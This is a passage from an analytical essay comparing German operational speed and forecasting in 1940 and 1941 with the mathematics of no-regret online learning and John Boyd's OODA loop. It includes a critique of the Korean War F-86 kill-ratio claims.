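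Meanwhile the Red Army was growing. By 1 July the Soviet Union had called up 5.3 million more men. By 1 August it had lost 46 divisions, formed 144 new ones and had 401 in all. This implies that it started with about 303, about 50% more than Halder expected. The Soviets formed about three divisions for each one they lost, so even if the Germans had destroyed divisions three times as fast, the Red Army would have been slightly larger on 1 August than on 22 June. The new divisions were weaker, and the Soviets could not have kept up that pace of recruitment indefinitely, but they only had to keep it up for longer than the Germans could keep advancing.

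The Germans also made the collapse they had predicted less likely by killing so many people, and they had hardly tried to predict how the Soviets would respond. Hitler told his senior commanders in March 1941 that the war against the Soviet Union would be one of extermination, and no contemporary source records any resistance from them. SS units, police and regular troops murdered Jews, Communists and many others, and prisoners of war died in huge numbers from hunger, cold and abuse. Millions of Soviet citizens were dead by the spring of 1942. Megargee points out that some people had at first welcomed the Germans as liberators from Stalin, and that the killing convinced the Soviets, rightly, that they had to win to survive.

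### When the campaign failed

David Stahel argues in *Operation Barbarossa and Germany's Defeat in the East* that German operations had already failed by the middle of August 1941, before the autumn rain. Many histories date the failure to the battle of Moscow in December. Stahel bases his conclusion on the war diaries and daily orders of the two largest armoured groups. Hitler knew that the German economy required a short war, and the plan depended on a small number of motorised divisions. Once these had worn themselves out without destroying the Red Army, the Germans had no other way to win quickly.

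Stahel borrows Clausewitz's idea of the culminating point, at which an attack has weakened so much that the defence becomes stronger. Dating this point to August is difficult because the German army was not yet weaker than its opponent in any ordinary sense, as its greatest victories later showed. Hitler overruled the generals who wanted to advance on Moscow and sent part of the central force south, where it encircled Kiev and captured over 600,000 soldiers. In October an offensive towards Moscow took more than 685,000 prisoners and opened a 480 km gap in the Soviet line.

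But Stahel's argument holds up well if it is limited to the plan. The Germans had expected to destroy the Red Army near the frontier within weeks, and by mid-August they had clearly failed. The Soviets lost well over a million men at Kiev and in the October battles but still had an army. Stahel's stronger claim, that the campaign was "unavoidably doomed" by mid-August, is harder to prove. Megargee describes both sides as exhausted by autumn, each hoping the other would quit.

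The October offensive stopped in the mud that comes to Russia every autumn. The Soviets had anticipated the mud, as the Germans should have, and they put 440,000 civilians to work digging defences in front of Moscow. When the ground froze, the Germans attacked again, on 15 November, but their winter clothing was in depots in Poland, and by early December they could go no farther.

The Soviets were the slower side, but in this case they had the better forecast. German intelligence reported that they were too exhausted to attack. But Stalin had learned that Japan did not intend to invade, and had released experienced divisions from Siberia. Without arousing suspicion, the Red Army massed twice as many men as the Germans at the points where it planned to attack, and drove them back.

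### A command that kept its assumptions

German officers in the field could change their plans within hours, but the high command took months to change its mind about the war. Halder's deputy started planning on 3 July for the period after victory. On 6 August Colonel Walter Warlimont, a senior planner at armed forces headquarters, wrote that the army would not reach its goals that year. On 1 September Hitler approved a paper stating that this might happen and, falsely, that the high command had always allowed for it. Yet in early October the army's chief supply officer expected the last great Soviet collapse at any moment.

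On 7 November Hitler admitted that the farthest objectives could not be reached in 1941. By then the average infantry division was at 65% of its full strength and the average armoured division at 35%. The same day Halder sent the armies a map for the coming weeks. Its "minimum" line ran at least 250 km east of Moscow, and the Germans had not yet reached Moscow itself. At a conference in Orsha on 13 November almost everyone objected, including Halder's own staff. Halder made some concessions but insisted on taking Moscow. When a supply officer explained how precarious the situation was, Halder clapped him on the back and told him that war also takes a little luck.

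Hitler ordered the army onto the defensive on 8 December, 17 weeks after Halder had counted 360 Soviet divisions. Even then, the commander-in-chief's order was to defend "after the conclusion" of the operation against Moscow, which the Soviets had already ended.

Megargee argues that the generals took in each piece of bad news without questioning the beliefs behind the plan. Because they believed the Soviets were inferior and close to collapse, they assumed each new Soviet army was the last and that one more blow made sense. The information was reaching headquarters, and Halder counted the Soviet divisions correctly, or nearly so. He drew the wrong conclusion from the count, so faster reports would not have helped him much.

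The army still had officers who could see the problem, as the staff at Orsha showed. But mission command did not give them the freedom to change the aims of the campaign, and fast decisions at the front could not correct a mistake about the enemy's reserves.

### How the two campaigns differed

The Channel is a little over 300 km from the German frontier in a straight line. The Germans gave Kleist's armoured group extra trucks carrying 4,800 tons of supplies, so it could more or less take what it needed with it. Jennings finds that Guderian's corps reached the coast at Calais without serious interruption. In the Soviet Union, an advance of that length was only the beginning, and the front widened as the Germans moved east.

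The French had little time to replace what they lost. Their best troops were in Belgium with the British, and once the Germans had cut them off, the rest of the French army had to hold a new line without them. Soviet losses were far larger, but the Soviets had more men, more space to retreat and several months to raise new armies.

A single operation could also come close to ending the war with France. The Germans had to fight a second set of battles in June, after Dunkirk, but the French government then gave up. No comparable blow was available against the Soviet Union, which expected extermination if it lost, though Halder thought the capture of Moscow might be one. His view was never tested because the Germans didn't take the city, and generals who wanted to blame Hitler for the defeat had an obvious reason to say the same afterwards. Even the fast campaign of 1940 settled less than it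 seemed to, because Britain fought on, and Hitler attacked the Soviet Union partly in the hope that Britain would then stop fighting.

Speed was most valuable to the Germans when they could finish a campaign before their opponent recovered. That depended on distances, reserves and politics, which they had to judge before they started. In 1941 the Soviets were disorganised and often slow, and lost battle after battle, yet they had enough time to learn and rebuild. The Germans were faster for most of the year, but they had planned for an enemy that could not recover in time.

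Two campaigns can't establish a rule, especially when they differ in so many ways. German control of the air over Sedan on the decisive day, for instance, may have mattered as much as how fast Guderian decided. Many of the best-known accounts also come from the losing generals. Stahel warns that they tended to present themselves either as far-sighted or as innocent victims of Hitler's interference, and Ruppelt adds that they found a receptive American audience after the war.

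Hindsight makes both results look more certain than they were. Stahel notes that no government at the time thought the invasion of the Soviet Union was likely to fail. If Lafontaine had given his order a few hours earlier, Guderian might now be remembered for disobeying his superiors and losing three armoured divisions on the far side of a river.

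## The mathematics of adapting without predicting, 1956 to 2026

The German generals of 1940 and 1941 all acted on forecasts, good or bad, so their campaigns don't show how well a side could do without forecasting. In the 1950s the mathematicians James Hannan and David Blackwell worked out an answer for contests that repeat many times.

In the simplest version, a learner (a person, an army or a program) chooses a strategy from a fixed list in each round. After each round, it finds out how well every strategy would have done. It assumes nothing about the next round, and an opponent may be arranging the results to hurt it.

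The learner's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the single strategy that turned out best. If it lost 430 rounds out of 1,000 and the best strategy would have lost 400, its regret is 30. Hannan proved in 1957 that a learner can make its regret per round shrink towards zero, whatever the results are. In the long run it does almost as well as if it had known from the start which strategy to stick to.

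Hannan was a US Army weather forecaster in the Second World War. *A Conversation with James Hannan* (Gilliland and Ramamoorthi, 2010) reports that he once told a pilot the low cloud would lift. The pilot took off and radioed from ten thousand feet that the cloud was solid all the way up. Few people understood Hannan's theorem until computer scientists rediscovered it in the 1990s.

Blackwell (1956), in *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs*, studied games in which each round produces several scores at once. He found a condition under which one player can steer the running average of the scores into a target region, whatever the other player does. Hannan's theorem follows if each score is the learner's result minus the result of one strategy on the list, and the target is the region where no score is negative. Whenever the average lies outside that region, the learner can set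 the odds of its next choice so that the average tends to move closer. Lehrer and Solan (2003), in *No-Regret with Bounded Computational Capacity*, consider this easier than Hannan's own proof. They also show that a learner can remember only the last k rounds and still keep its average regret below a constant times 1/√k.

The best single strategy may be a poor standard, however. Suppose the guard in the two-site model changes sites every night. Raiding the same site every night succeeds half the time, whichever site it is, so an attacker who succeeds half the time has no regret. An attacker who knew the guard's habit would never fail. If the list of strategies also includes "raid the site where the guard was yesterday", that strategy always succeeds, and a learner with low regret will succeed almost every time. Whoever draws up the list has to think of that strategy beforehand, but doesn't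 have to know that it is the right one.

### Multiplicative weights

The multiplicative weights algorithm is the best-known method for keeping regret low. Suppose there are N strategies and every loss lies between 0 and 1.

1. Give each strategy a weight of 1.
2. Pick a strategy at random, with a probability equal to its share of the total weight.
3. After the round, note the loss ℓ of every strategy, including the ones not picked.
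4. Multiply each strategy's weight by e^(−ηℓ), where η is a learning rate chosen in advance, and go back to step 2.

The random choice is essential. If the learner always followed the strategy with the most weight, an opponent who knew the method could make that strategy lose every round. With two strategies, the learner would lose all T rounds, while the better strategy would lose at most half of them.

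With a suitable learning rate, the expected regret after T rounds is at most √(T ln N / 2). The proof follows the total weight, which starts at N. If the best strategy has a total loss of L*, its own weight ends at e^(−ηL*), and the total can't end up lower than that. Each round also shrinks the total. By an inequality of Wassily Hoeffding, who had been one of Hannan's teachers, a round in which the learner's expected loss is x multiplies the total weight by at most e^(−ηx + η²/8). If the learner's expected loss over all T rounds is L, then

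e^(−ηL*) ≤ N e^(−ηL + η²T/8)

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

L − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8

The right-hand side is smallest when η = √(8 ln N / T), where it equals √(T ln N / 2). The bound holds because large losses by the learner make the total weight fall a lot, which can happen only if even the best strategy did badly.

With 100 strategies, the bounds are as follows.

| Rounds | Most the learner can expect to lose per round by not knowing the best strategy | Weight a strategy keeps after a loss of 1 |
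|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.34 | 26% |
| 100 | 0.15 | 54% |
| 1,000 | 0.048 | 83% |
| 10,000 | 0.015 | 94% |

Ignorance causes very little loss over 10,000 rounds, but over 20 rounds it can make the learner lose a third of everything at stake. With so few rounds, the learner also has to abandon strategies after one or two losses, when a good strategy may only have been unlucky. The number of strategies matters much less, since going from 100 to 10,000 raises the bound by only 41%.

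Gravin, Peres and Sivan proved in *Tight Lower Bounds for Multiplicative Weights Algorithmic Families* (2016) that the bound is essentially exact for this algorithm in long games. Their opponent divides the strategies into two halves that alternate in doing well, so the learner keeps slightly favouring the half that is about to do badly. In a game of 10,000 rounds, this alternation lasts for about 9,000. One strategy then starts to do well in every round, and the learner is slow to shift its weight to that strategy.

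### More rounds and more results

In this setting, speed can replace foresight. Suppose a contest lasts 20 weeks and a learner has 100 strategies. If it completes one decision cycle a week, its regret bound is 0.34 per round. If it completes one a day, it gets 140 rounds and the bound falls to 0.13. The returns diminish, since each doubling of the rounds cuts the bound by only 29%.

More rounds help only if they bring more results. *Online learning with graph-structured feedback against adaptive adversaries* (Feng and Loh, 2018) quotes a bound for a learner that chooses among N strategies and sees results in only m of its T rounds on average. Its regret is at most T√(2 ln N / m), or √(2 ln N / m) per round, so the per-round bound does not depend on the number of rounds. With 100 strategies and results from an average of 100 rounds, the bound is 0.30 per round whether the learner acts 100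 times or 10,000 times.

Late results have a similar effect. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) describes a method from 2002 for a learner whose results always arrive d rounds late. The method runs d + 1 copies of the ordinary algorithm, which take turns. Each copy's last result arrives before its next turn, so each plays a shorter game without delay. For multiplicative weights, this raises the regret bound by a factor of √(d + 1). In general no method can do better, because an opponent can hold the results steady for d + 1 rounds and change them just as the learner begins to receive them.

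Deciding faster than the results come back doesn't improve the guarantee. Suppose a headquarters has 100 strategies and 100 days, and learns the result of each decision a day later. If it decides once a day, its bound is 0.15 per round. If it decides 100 times a day, it plays 10,000 rounds, but each result arrives 99 rounds late and the bound is still 0.15.

Delay does much less harm when there is no opponent. If each round's results are independent draws from the same odds, like throws of a loaded die, delay adds to the regret instead of multiplying it, so its share of the total shrinks as the rounds go on.

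Prediction still helps a learner that has these guarantees. *Online Learning with Predictable Sequences* (Rakhlin and Sridharan, 2012) studies a learner that starts each round by guessing the opponent's move, for example by averaging the moves so far. The bound on its regret grows with the squared errors of those guesses. With a well-chosen learning rate and no delay, halving the errors lowers the bound on average regret about as much as quadrupling the number of rounds. In this sense foresight and speed can substitute for each other, though only against opponents whose moves don't depend on the learner's.

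### An opponent who reacts

The prisoner's dilemma is a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the usual scoring, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose a learner plays the game repeatedly against tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies the learner's previous move.

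A learner that always defects against tit-for-tat earns 5 points in the first round and 1 in each later round, or 104 points over 100 rounds. It has no regret, because cooperating throughout would have earned only 3 points against the moves that tit-for-tat actually made. But tit-for-tat made those moves because the learner kept defecting, and if the learner had cooperated from the start, it would have earned 300 points.

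Multiplicative weights falls into this trap. Whatever tit-for-tat does in a given round, defecting earns 1 or 2 points more in that round than cooperating, so defection gains weight until the learner hardly ever cooperates. Faster cycles make this happen sooner. The theorem still holds. *Near Optimal Memory-Regret Tradeoff for Online Learning* (Peng and Rubinstein, 2023) explains that the algorithm keeps its regret low even if an opponent adapts to its past choices, but low regret no longer means that the learner is doing well.

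Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, trace the problem to how regret is defined. Ordinary regret compares the learner's results with what different moves would have earned if the opponent had still reacted to the learner's actual moves. They describe a learner as "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad" if it lowers its regret by provoking the opponent into punishing every action equally, so that no alternative would have done better.

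They proposed policy regret instead, which counts how the opponent would have reacted. Let f_t(X_1, …, X_t) be the loss in round t, which may depend on everything the learner has done so far. Then

policy regret = E[ Σ f_t(X_1, …, X_t) ] − min over y of Σ f_t(y, …, y)

Here E means the expected value, and y is an action the learner could have taken in every round. In ordinary regret, the second sum uses f_t(X_1, …, X_{t−1}, y), which keeps the past actions fixed and changes only the latest one. The learner that always defected against tit-for-tat has a policy regret of 196 points after 100 rounds.

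No learner can guarantee low policy regret against every opponent. Suppose a learner has two actions, A and B, and is at least as likely to open with A as with B. An opponent can give it a loss of 1 in every later round if it opened with A, and no loss if it opened with B. The learner then loses at least half a point per round on average from then on, while a learner that always played B would lose nothing. Playing more rounds doesn't help, because only the first choice affects the losses. Ordinary regret is zero here, since every action gives the same loss from the second round on.

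### Holding still long enough to learn

Learning becomes possible again if the opponent has bounded memory, meaning that its reaction depends only on the learner's last m moves. For tit-for-tat, m is one. Arora and colleagues show that a learner can then succeed by slowing down. It picks an action, repeats it for a block of rounds longer than the opponent's memory, and treats the average result as if it came from a single round. The first m rounds of each block still reflect the learner's earlier actions, but the rest show how the opponent responds to the new one.

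Defecting for a whole 16-round block against tit-for-tat averages 1 point per round, or 1.25 if the previous block was cooperative. Cooperating for the whole block averages 3, or 2.8 after a block of defection. A learner can detect that cooperation scores higher by comparing whole blocks, but never by comparing single rounds.

Slowing down weakens the regret guarantee. The algorithm EXP3 is a relative of multiplicative weights for learners that see the result of their own action but not of the alternatives. With two actions and 10,000 rounds, its ordinary regret is at most about 0.03 per round. Against an opponent that remembers one move, the best block length is about 16 rounds, and the bound on policy regret is then about 0.19 per round. Over T rounds, the bound on total policy regret grows in proportion to T^(2/3), compared with √T for ordinary regret. Halving the average bound therefore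 takes eight times as many rounds instead of four.

The longer the opponent's memory, the longer the blocks also have to be. If an opponent takes a month to forgive, each experiment has to last more than a month, however fast the learner thinks.

Changing course can take time and resources even if nobody reacts, because troops have to march and factories have to retool. Feng and Loh report that when each switch adds one unit of loss, regret over T rounds still grows only as √T if the learner sees how all its options would have done. If it sees only its own results, regret grows as T^(2/3), because it has to switch to find out about the alternatives. Ignoring constants, regret over a million rounds is 1,000 in the first case and 10,000 in the second.

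Feng and Loh also proved that an opponent that remembers only one move can impose the slower rate on a learner, even if the learner sees how every option would do in the current round. In their example, each round's loss depends on the learner's previous action, plus a penalty for switching. The learner can work out the current switching penalty by comparing its options, but it can't learn how the actions it didn't take in the previous round would have turned out.

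### When the two kinds of regret conflict

Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, set out to prove that a learner sometimes cannot keep both kinds of regret low. In their example, a learner whose last two actions were the same earns ½ for repeating that action and 1 for switching. If its last two actions differed, it earns 0 whichever action it takes.

A learner that always plays the same action earns ½ per round. It has no policy regret, but its ordinary regret is large because switching would have earned twice as much in every round. A learner that alternates between two actions earns nothing, yet has no ordinary regret because no other choice would have earned anything either.

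The example as described has a loophole. A learner that repeats the pattern A, A, B, B earns 1 and 0 in turn, which also averages ½, and neither kind of regret is large. Having the opponent look back over three rounds closes the loophole. Switching as often as possible then earns 1 only once every three rounds, so steady repetition is better and the conflict can't be avoided.

The paper also shows that both kinds of regret stay low if both sides use low-regret algorithms that respond only slightly to the other side's last few moves. Multiplicative weights meets this condition because each round changes the weights only a little, but tit-for-tat does not, because one defection changes its next move completely. Ordinary regret is therefore a reasonable guide against an opponent who adjusts gradually, but a poor one against an opponent who retaliates at once.

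### Learning how the opponent responds

These models leave out much of what makes war hard, such as hidden forces and moves that change the situation for later moves. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, June 2026) includes both. The learner plays many episodes of a multi-step game in which each side gets its own partial observations of the situation. In each episode, the opponent's behaviour depends on the last m policies the learner has used, where a policy is a complete rule for what to do after any series of observations.

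Arora proved that policy regret in such games can grow as slowly as √T, and that no algorithm can improve on this rate. Arora's algorithm uses all its data to fit models of the game and the opponent's reactions, and keeps every model that fits nearly as well as the best one. It then picks the policy with the highest payoff under the most favourable of these models. It plays this policy for m − 1 episodes, discarding the data, while the opponent's behaviour settles. Then it keeps playing, for up to 2 episodes at first, then 4, then 8 and so on. After every episode it checks whether its chosen model still fits the data, and if not, it stops and picks again.

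Without the test, the same algorithm on a fixed timetable can lose T/4 or more, because it may commit to a bad policy for much of the game. In 10,000 episodes, at most 14 policies run for their full planned length. The learner checks its model after every episode but is designed to change policy only when the evidence requires it, because each change starts another settling period.

These settling periods can be long. Arora also covers opponents whose memory fades gradually instead of stopping at a fixed point. In a game of 10,000 episodes, the algorithm needs 99 settling episodes after every change if an old policy loses a tenth of its influence with each episode, and 990 if it loses only a hundredth.

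The rate is better than T^(2/3) because the learner knows more at the start. The set of possible models it is given must include the true one, and a few observations in a row must reveal enough about the hidden situation. The opponent must also react smoothly, meaning a small change in the learner's policy causes only a small change in the opponent's. Arora cites a counterexample by Sang and Nguyen-Tang (2025), who showed that without a condition of this kind, low policy regret is impossible even if the opponent's memory is short. This learner does well because it learns to forecast how the opponent will respond to policies it hasn't tried.

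Even then, the guarantee may take a very long time to become useful. Consider a small game with 10 hidden situations and 10 steps, in which each side has 2 actions and 5 possible observations, and a single observation is informative enough. Without its logarithms and unspecified constants, Arora's bound falls below the worst possible score only after about five billion episodes. Actual learning could be much faster than the bound, but five billion is far more campaigns than any army fights. Choosing the policy can also take an impractical amount of computing, which the bound does not include.

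### Contests without a second try

For a single round with 100 strategies, the multiplicative weights bound is 1.5, which is useless because no loss can exceed 1. The bound drops below 0.1 only after 231 rounds. A learner without a forecast makes its first choice at random and gives up a strategy only after seeing it lose. German officers in the summer of 1941 roughly met the theorem's conditions, because they fought thousands of small actions and often had results within hours, but the decision to invade the Soviet Union was a single round, for which the bound gives no useful guarantee.

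The theorems also assume that there will always be a next round. Over 10,000 rounds, the bound allows a learner with 100 strategies to lose up to about 152 units more than the best strategy. An army can probably bear that if each unit is a lost skirmish, but if a single unit is the loss of the army, the learner never reaches the later rounds in which the average improves. In the model, an opponent with bounded memory can't do permanent damage, because its responses depend only on the learner's recent moves. Arora and colleagues cite related work by Ryabko and Hutter (2008), who proved that a learner can eventually do well in an environment that lets it recover quickly from mistakes.

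Before making an irreversible choice, a learner can sometimes run war games or study other people's wars, and adjust its weights based on the results. This works if the results don't depend on who is playing, but much less well if they depend on how a particular opponent will respond to a particular move, because nobody has seen that response yet. The learner then needs to forecast the response, however quickly it could adapt afterwards.

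## Boyd's theory of the decision cycle and its critics, 1976 to 2025

Learning algorithms improve a player's own choices, but John Boyd, a fighter pilot who retired from the US Air Force as a colonel in 1975, was more interested in how one side's quick decisions affect the other. He argued that an opponent that keeps falling behind events stops understanding what is happening and then loses the ability to coordinate its actions. His model of the decision cycle, the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), is probably the best-known argument for speed in modern military thought.

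In the popular version of Boyd's theory, whoever completes the decision cycle faster wins. It is hard to establish how far Boyd believed this, because he gave more than 1,500 briefings, kept rewriting his slides and published almost nothing. Air University Press printed one set of slides, from August 1987, as *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (Boyd, 2018). Brown and Osinga (2025) added transcripts of his recorded lectures in *Snowmobiles and Grand Ideals*. Ian Brown, a US Marine Corps pilot, and Frans Osinga, a retired Dutch air commodore, had both already written books about Boyd and are broadly sympathetic to him.

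### When a picture of the world stops fitting

Boyd's essay *Destruction and Creation* (1976) is about how people revise the mental pictures of the world that they use to make decisions, and it hardly discusses speed. In his account, once a picture seems to fit, people stop looking for alternatives and refine it, and it guides what they look at next. Boyd thought this refinement eventually makes the picture fit worse, because facts turn up that it can't account for. His remedy was to take several pictures apart, look for features that the parts have in common, and build a new picture from them, which will in time need the same treatment.

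Boyd compared the process to building the first snowmobile out of parts of older machines. In a 1989 lecture he also imagined that people who had only seen pyramids from the side would think they were triangles, people who had only seen them from above would think they were squares, and each group would think the other were idiots.

Boyd supported the argument with three famous results. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent system containing ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Werner Heisenberg showed that nobody can measure a particle's position and velocity exactly at the same time. The second law of thermodynamics says that disorder grows in a closed system. None of these tells us much about generals. In the form Boyd used, Heisenberg's principle is

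ΔV × ΔQ > h/m

where ΔV is the uncertainty in velocity, ΔQ the uncertainty in position, h a very small constant and m the object's mass. If a radar could locate a ten-tonne aircraft to the nearest millimetre, the principle would leave an uncertainty in its speed of less than 10⁻³⁴ metres per second. Boyd knew that the effect fades for large objects, and used the principle as an analogy for observers who are too close to what they observe.

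Some critics call Boyd's analogies from physics pseudoscience. Osinga replies that eminent scientists, including Heisenberg, also borrowed ideas across fields, but that doesn't make Boyd's analogies valid. His claim about people is more convincing without the physics. In 1941, for example, Franz Halder's staff counted the Soviet divisions about right but still believed that the Red Army was about to collapse.

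### Quickness and speed

In the early 1970s two prototype fighters, the YF-16 and the YF-17, competed in test flights. Boyd had helped develop a method for comparing how well aircraft manoeuvre at different speeds and altitudes, and it predicted a close contest. But the YF-16 did much better. Boyd attributed this to how quickly the YF-16 could switch from one manoeuvre to another, and he called such switches fast transients.

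A fast aircraft covers a lot of distance in a short time, while a quick one can rapidly change what it is doing. A pilot with an enemy behind them may slow down and turn so sharply that the attacker flies past and becomes the target. The same distinction applies to armies. A column may be fast enough to march 40 km a day down one road without being quick enough to turn onto another within the hour.

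From there Boyd jumped to war in general. In his slides, he advised working at a faster tempo than the opponent or, "better yet", getting inside the opponent's loop. His three examples were the German victory of 1940, the air war over Korea and an Israeli raid in 1976. He also advised a side to compress its own time and stretch out the opponent's. Thinking faster does only the first, but a side can do the second by cutting telephone cables, as German bombers did at Sedan.

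### How an opponent falls behind

Suppose an attacker changes the direction of its main thrust every four hours, and a defender needs six hours to notice a thrust, decide what to do and move its reserves. The reserves arrive two hours after the attacker has turned elsewhere. Halving the delay to three hours would get them there an hour before the turn each time, but cutting it to five would still leave them an hour late.

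The slow defender's delays grow only if it tries to answer every thrust. If it takes them in order, it finishes with one every six hours while a new one begins every four, so at hour 48 its reserves arrive to meet a thrust that began 20 hours earlier. If it skips older thrusts and always answers the latest, it is still late, but it never responds to one that began more than eight hours before.

Boyd expected the delays to cause confusion and distrust as well as wasted effort. When the reserves arrive and find nobody there, their commander can't tell whether the report was false, the enemy has moved or a subordinate has blundered. Headquarters with different outdated pictures of the battle send each other contradictory reports. Officers who have been surprised several times become frightened, stop trusting one another and spend their time on their own side's confusion instead of the enemy.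 Osinga adds that errors can grow, because each late response feeds into the next round of decisions. Many units may still be intact by the end, but they no longer act together, so the attacker can deal with them one at a time.

The mathematics of learning supports only the first part of this theory. It shows that late results weaken the guarantee on a learner's performance, but not that they cause panic. The collapse depends on fear, overload and mistrust, so its likelihood varies greatly between people and organisations. The French 55th Division fell apart at Sedan within hours, while the Red Army kept fighting even though it was late, surprised and confused for much of 1941. A defender can also avoid competing on speed by holding a few important places and ignoring most of the attacker's moves.

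Boyd recommended irregularity as well as speed. In a lecture at 66, he said the aim was to make the opponent's world "incompressible", meaning that no simple rule can summarise it. The guard in the two-site model is incompressible in this sense because he or she in effect tosses a coin every night, which is why a shorter delay did not help there. A slow side can therefore protect itself from a quicker one by being hard to predict.

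### Why orientation came to matter most

In *The Korean War and the OODA Loop*, Robinson notes that Boyd described an "observation-decision-action loop" in a 1978 briefing. The missing step, orientation, later became the centre of the theory. It covers the beliefs, experience and analysis through which people interpret what they observe. For example, an officer who learns that enemy trucks are moving at night will see preparations for an attack or signs of a retreat, depending on which the officer expects.

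In *Organic Design for Command and Control*, a briefing he first drafted in 1982, Boyd called orientation the *Schwerpunkt* (German for "main effort") because it shapes how people observe, decide and act. He traced orientation to genetic heritage, cultural traditions, previous experience and current circumstances.

Boyd first drew the loop in June 1995, less than two years before he died, in a set of five slides called *The Essence of Winning and Losing*. The drawing is more complicated than the circle in most textbooks. Observations feed into orientation, orientation into a decision and the decision into an action. Boyd labelled the decision a hypothesis and the action a test, and arrows carry the results of both back to observation. Two more arrows, marked "implicit guidance and control", run directly from orientation to observation and to action.

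These last arrows mean that people can act without making a separate decision. A trained pilot who recognises an attack turns at once. Similarly, the Prussian generals marched towards the guns at Spicheren before any order came, because they and Kameke had learned to see such situations alike. Boyd thought that shared training and trust could replace much of an army's explicit communication, which saves time and leaves less to go wrong.

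The shortcut depends on sound orientation, because a pilot who misreads the attack will turn at once in the wrong direction. Osinga argues that an organisation that reacts very fast but is constantly surprised has evidently learned nothing. Boyd wanted people with different backgrounds to face varied situations together so that they would have more than one way of reading events. They also needed enough of a common outlook to act without orders. These aims are in tension, and Boyd offered no rule for balancing them.

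In this mature form of the theory, orientation includes expectations about what the opponent will do, and quick action is valuable partly because it tests them. Speed therefore does not replace foresight. A side with a poor forecast can still do well if it soon learns that the forecast is wrong, survives the discovery and is willing to change its mind. In August 1941 the Germans had soon learned that their forecast was wrong and had survived the discovery, but they were unwilling to change their minds.

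Osinga says that the popular reading of the loop holds only at the tactical level. This is too generous to Boyd, whose slides also use the phrase about operating inside the opponent's loops under "grand tactics", roughly the operational level, and in the statement of the theory's central theme. Osinga himself concedes that Boyd often suggested that the faster side wins, so the popular version does repeat something Boyd said, although it leaves out most of his theory.

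### Maneuver warfare

Boyd's ideas reached the US armed forces after Vietnam, when they were preparing to fight a larger Soviet army in Europe and could not expect to win by trading losses. Boyd distinguished attrition warfare, which wears the enemy down by destroying people and equipment, from maneuver conflict and moral conflict. Maneuver conflict uses surprise and ambiguity to disorient the enemy and split its forces into isolated pieces. Moral conflict attacks the trust and courage that hold people together.

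The US Marine Corps based its doctrine of maneuver warfare largely on these ideas. The doctrine uses tempo, surprise and mission command to try to break the enemy's ability to act coherently. Colonel Michael Wyly, who taught Marine officers at Quantico, Virginia, often invited Boyd to lecture there. William Lind, a civilian reformer, published a handbook on maneuver warfare in 1985. The Corps made the doctrine official in 1989 with the manual *Warfighting*. According to Brown and Osinga, the manual's author, Captain John Schmitt, used Boyd's briefings as a primary reference.

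Official adoption shows that many officers found the theory persuasive and useful, but it is weak evidence that the theory is true. A small force that expects to fight larger ones has an obvious reason to like a doctrine under which it could win without superior numbers.

### The kill ratio over Korea

Many people first learned of the loop through a story about the Korean War. The US Air Force reported that its F-86 Sabres had shot down ten Soviet-built MiG-15s for every Sabre lost. In 1977 Boyd put the ratio at about 11 to 1. The ratio was puzzling because the MiG climbed and accelerated better and could fly higher. Boyd pointed to the Sabre's bubble canopy, which gave its pilots a better view, and its hydraulic controls, which let them switch manoeuvres more easily. On this account, Sabre pilots won because they completed the loop faster.

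Robinson, an Australian army reservist, withdrew the 10:1 figure he had used in his own book on Boyd after the historian Michael Hankins told him it was almost certainly wrong. His article collects other estimates by the historians Kenneth Werrell, Douglas Dildy with Warren Thompson, and Thomas McKelvey Cleaver, and by Walter Kross, an air force officer.

| Estimate | MiG-15s lost for each F-86 lost |
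|---|---|
| US Far East Air Forces, final report on the war | 10 |
| Werrell | 8.2 |
| Dildy and Thompson, all MiG-15 units | 5.8 |
| Dildy and Thompson, two elite Soviet divisions | 1.4 |
| Dildy and Thompson, all other MiG-15 units | 9.1 |
| Kross, up to December 1952 | 4.9 |
| Kross, last six months of the war | 20 |
| Cleaver | 1.1 to 1.5 |

The estimates vary so much partly because the wartime records are unreliable. The Americans attributed only 110 of their 224 lost Sabres to enemy action. Cleaver found that they did not count an aircraft as a combat loss if it got back to base, even if it never flew again. By 1952 they also accepted film as proof of a victory when nobody had seen the MiG crash or explode.

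Dildy and Thompson's figures are the most useful for testing Boyd's explanation. If their three ratios cover the same set of losses, the two elite Soviet divisions shot down about 42% of the Sabres lost and suffered only about 10% of the MiG losses. Canopies and controls can't explain why these divisions did so much better than the other MiG units, which flew the same type of aircraft. The difference probably came from training and experience. The Soviets replaced both divisions in early 1952 with inexperienced ones, and because they rotated whole units at once, the new pilots had no veterans to learn from.

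Other MiG losses had little to do with decisions in a dogfight. The aircraft could flip over and go into a spin at very high speed, so some crashed without being fired on. Nearly half of the losses of the two replacement divisions between January and August 1952 came during take-off or landing, when American pilots waited above the airfields to ambush them. Other circumstances also improved the Sabre's record. The Soviets wanted to hide their part in the war, so they forbade their pilots to cross the coast, which let damaged Sabres escape out to sea. By the time Boyd reached Korea in March 1953, four months before the war ended, the Americans had many more Sabres and the Soviet pilots had become cautious.

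Boyd's defenders reply that the loop was never based on Korea. Brown (2021), in *Opportunity Lost*, reproduces a note from the early 1980s in which Boyd, writing in the margin of a critique, stated that the idea came from the YF-16 and YF-17 tests. But Korea was his leading example in 1978 and was still on his slides in 1987, so the theory does lose some of its support. The prototype tests can't replace it, because they suggest that quick switching makes a better fighter, but nobody in those tests was trying to confuse an enemy.

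A lower ratio doesn't refute the theory either, because nobody measured how long the pilots took to observe, orient, decide and act. If better training explains the American successes, Boyd's supporters can answer that trained pilots orient faster. That may well be true, but the theory is hard to test if it can explain any result this way. A test would have to time both sides' decisions and compare pilots of similar skill in similar aircraft.

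### History from German generals

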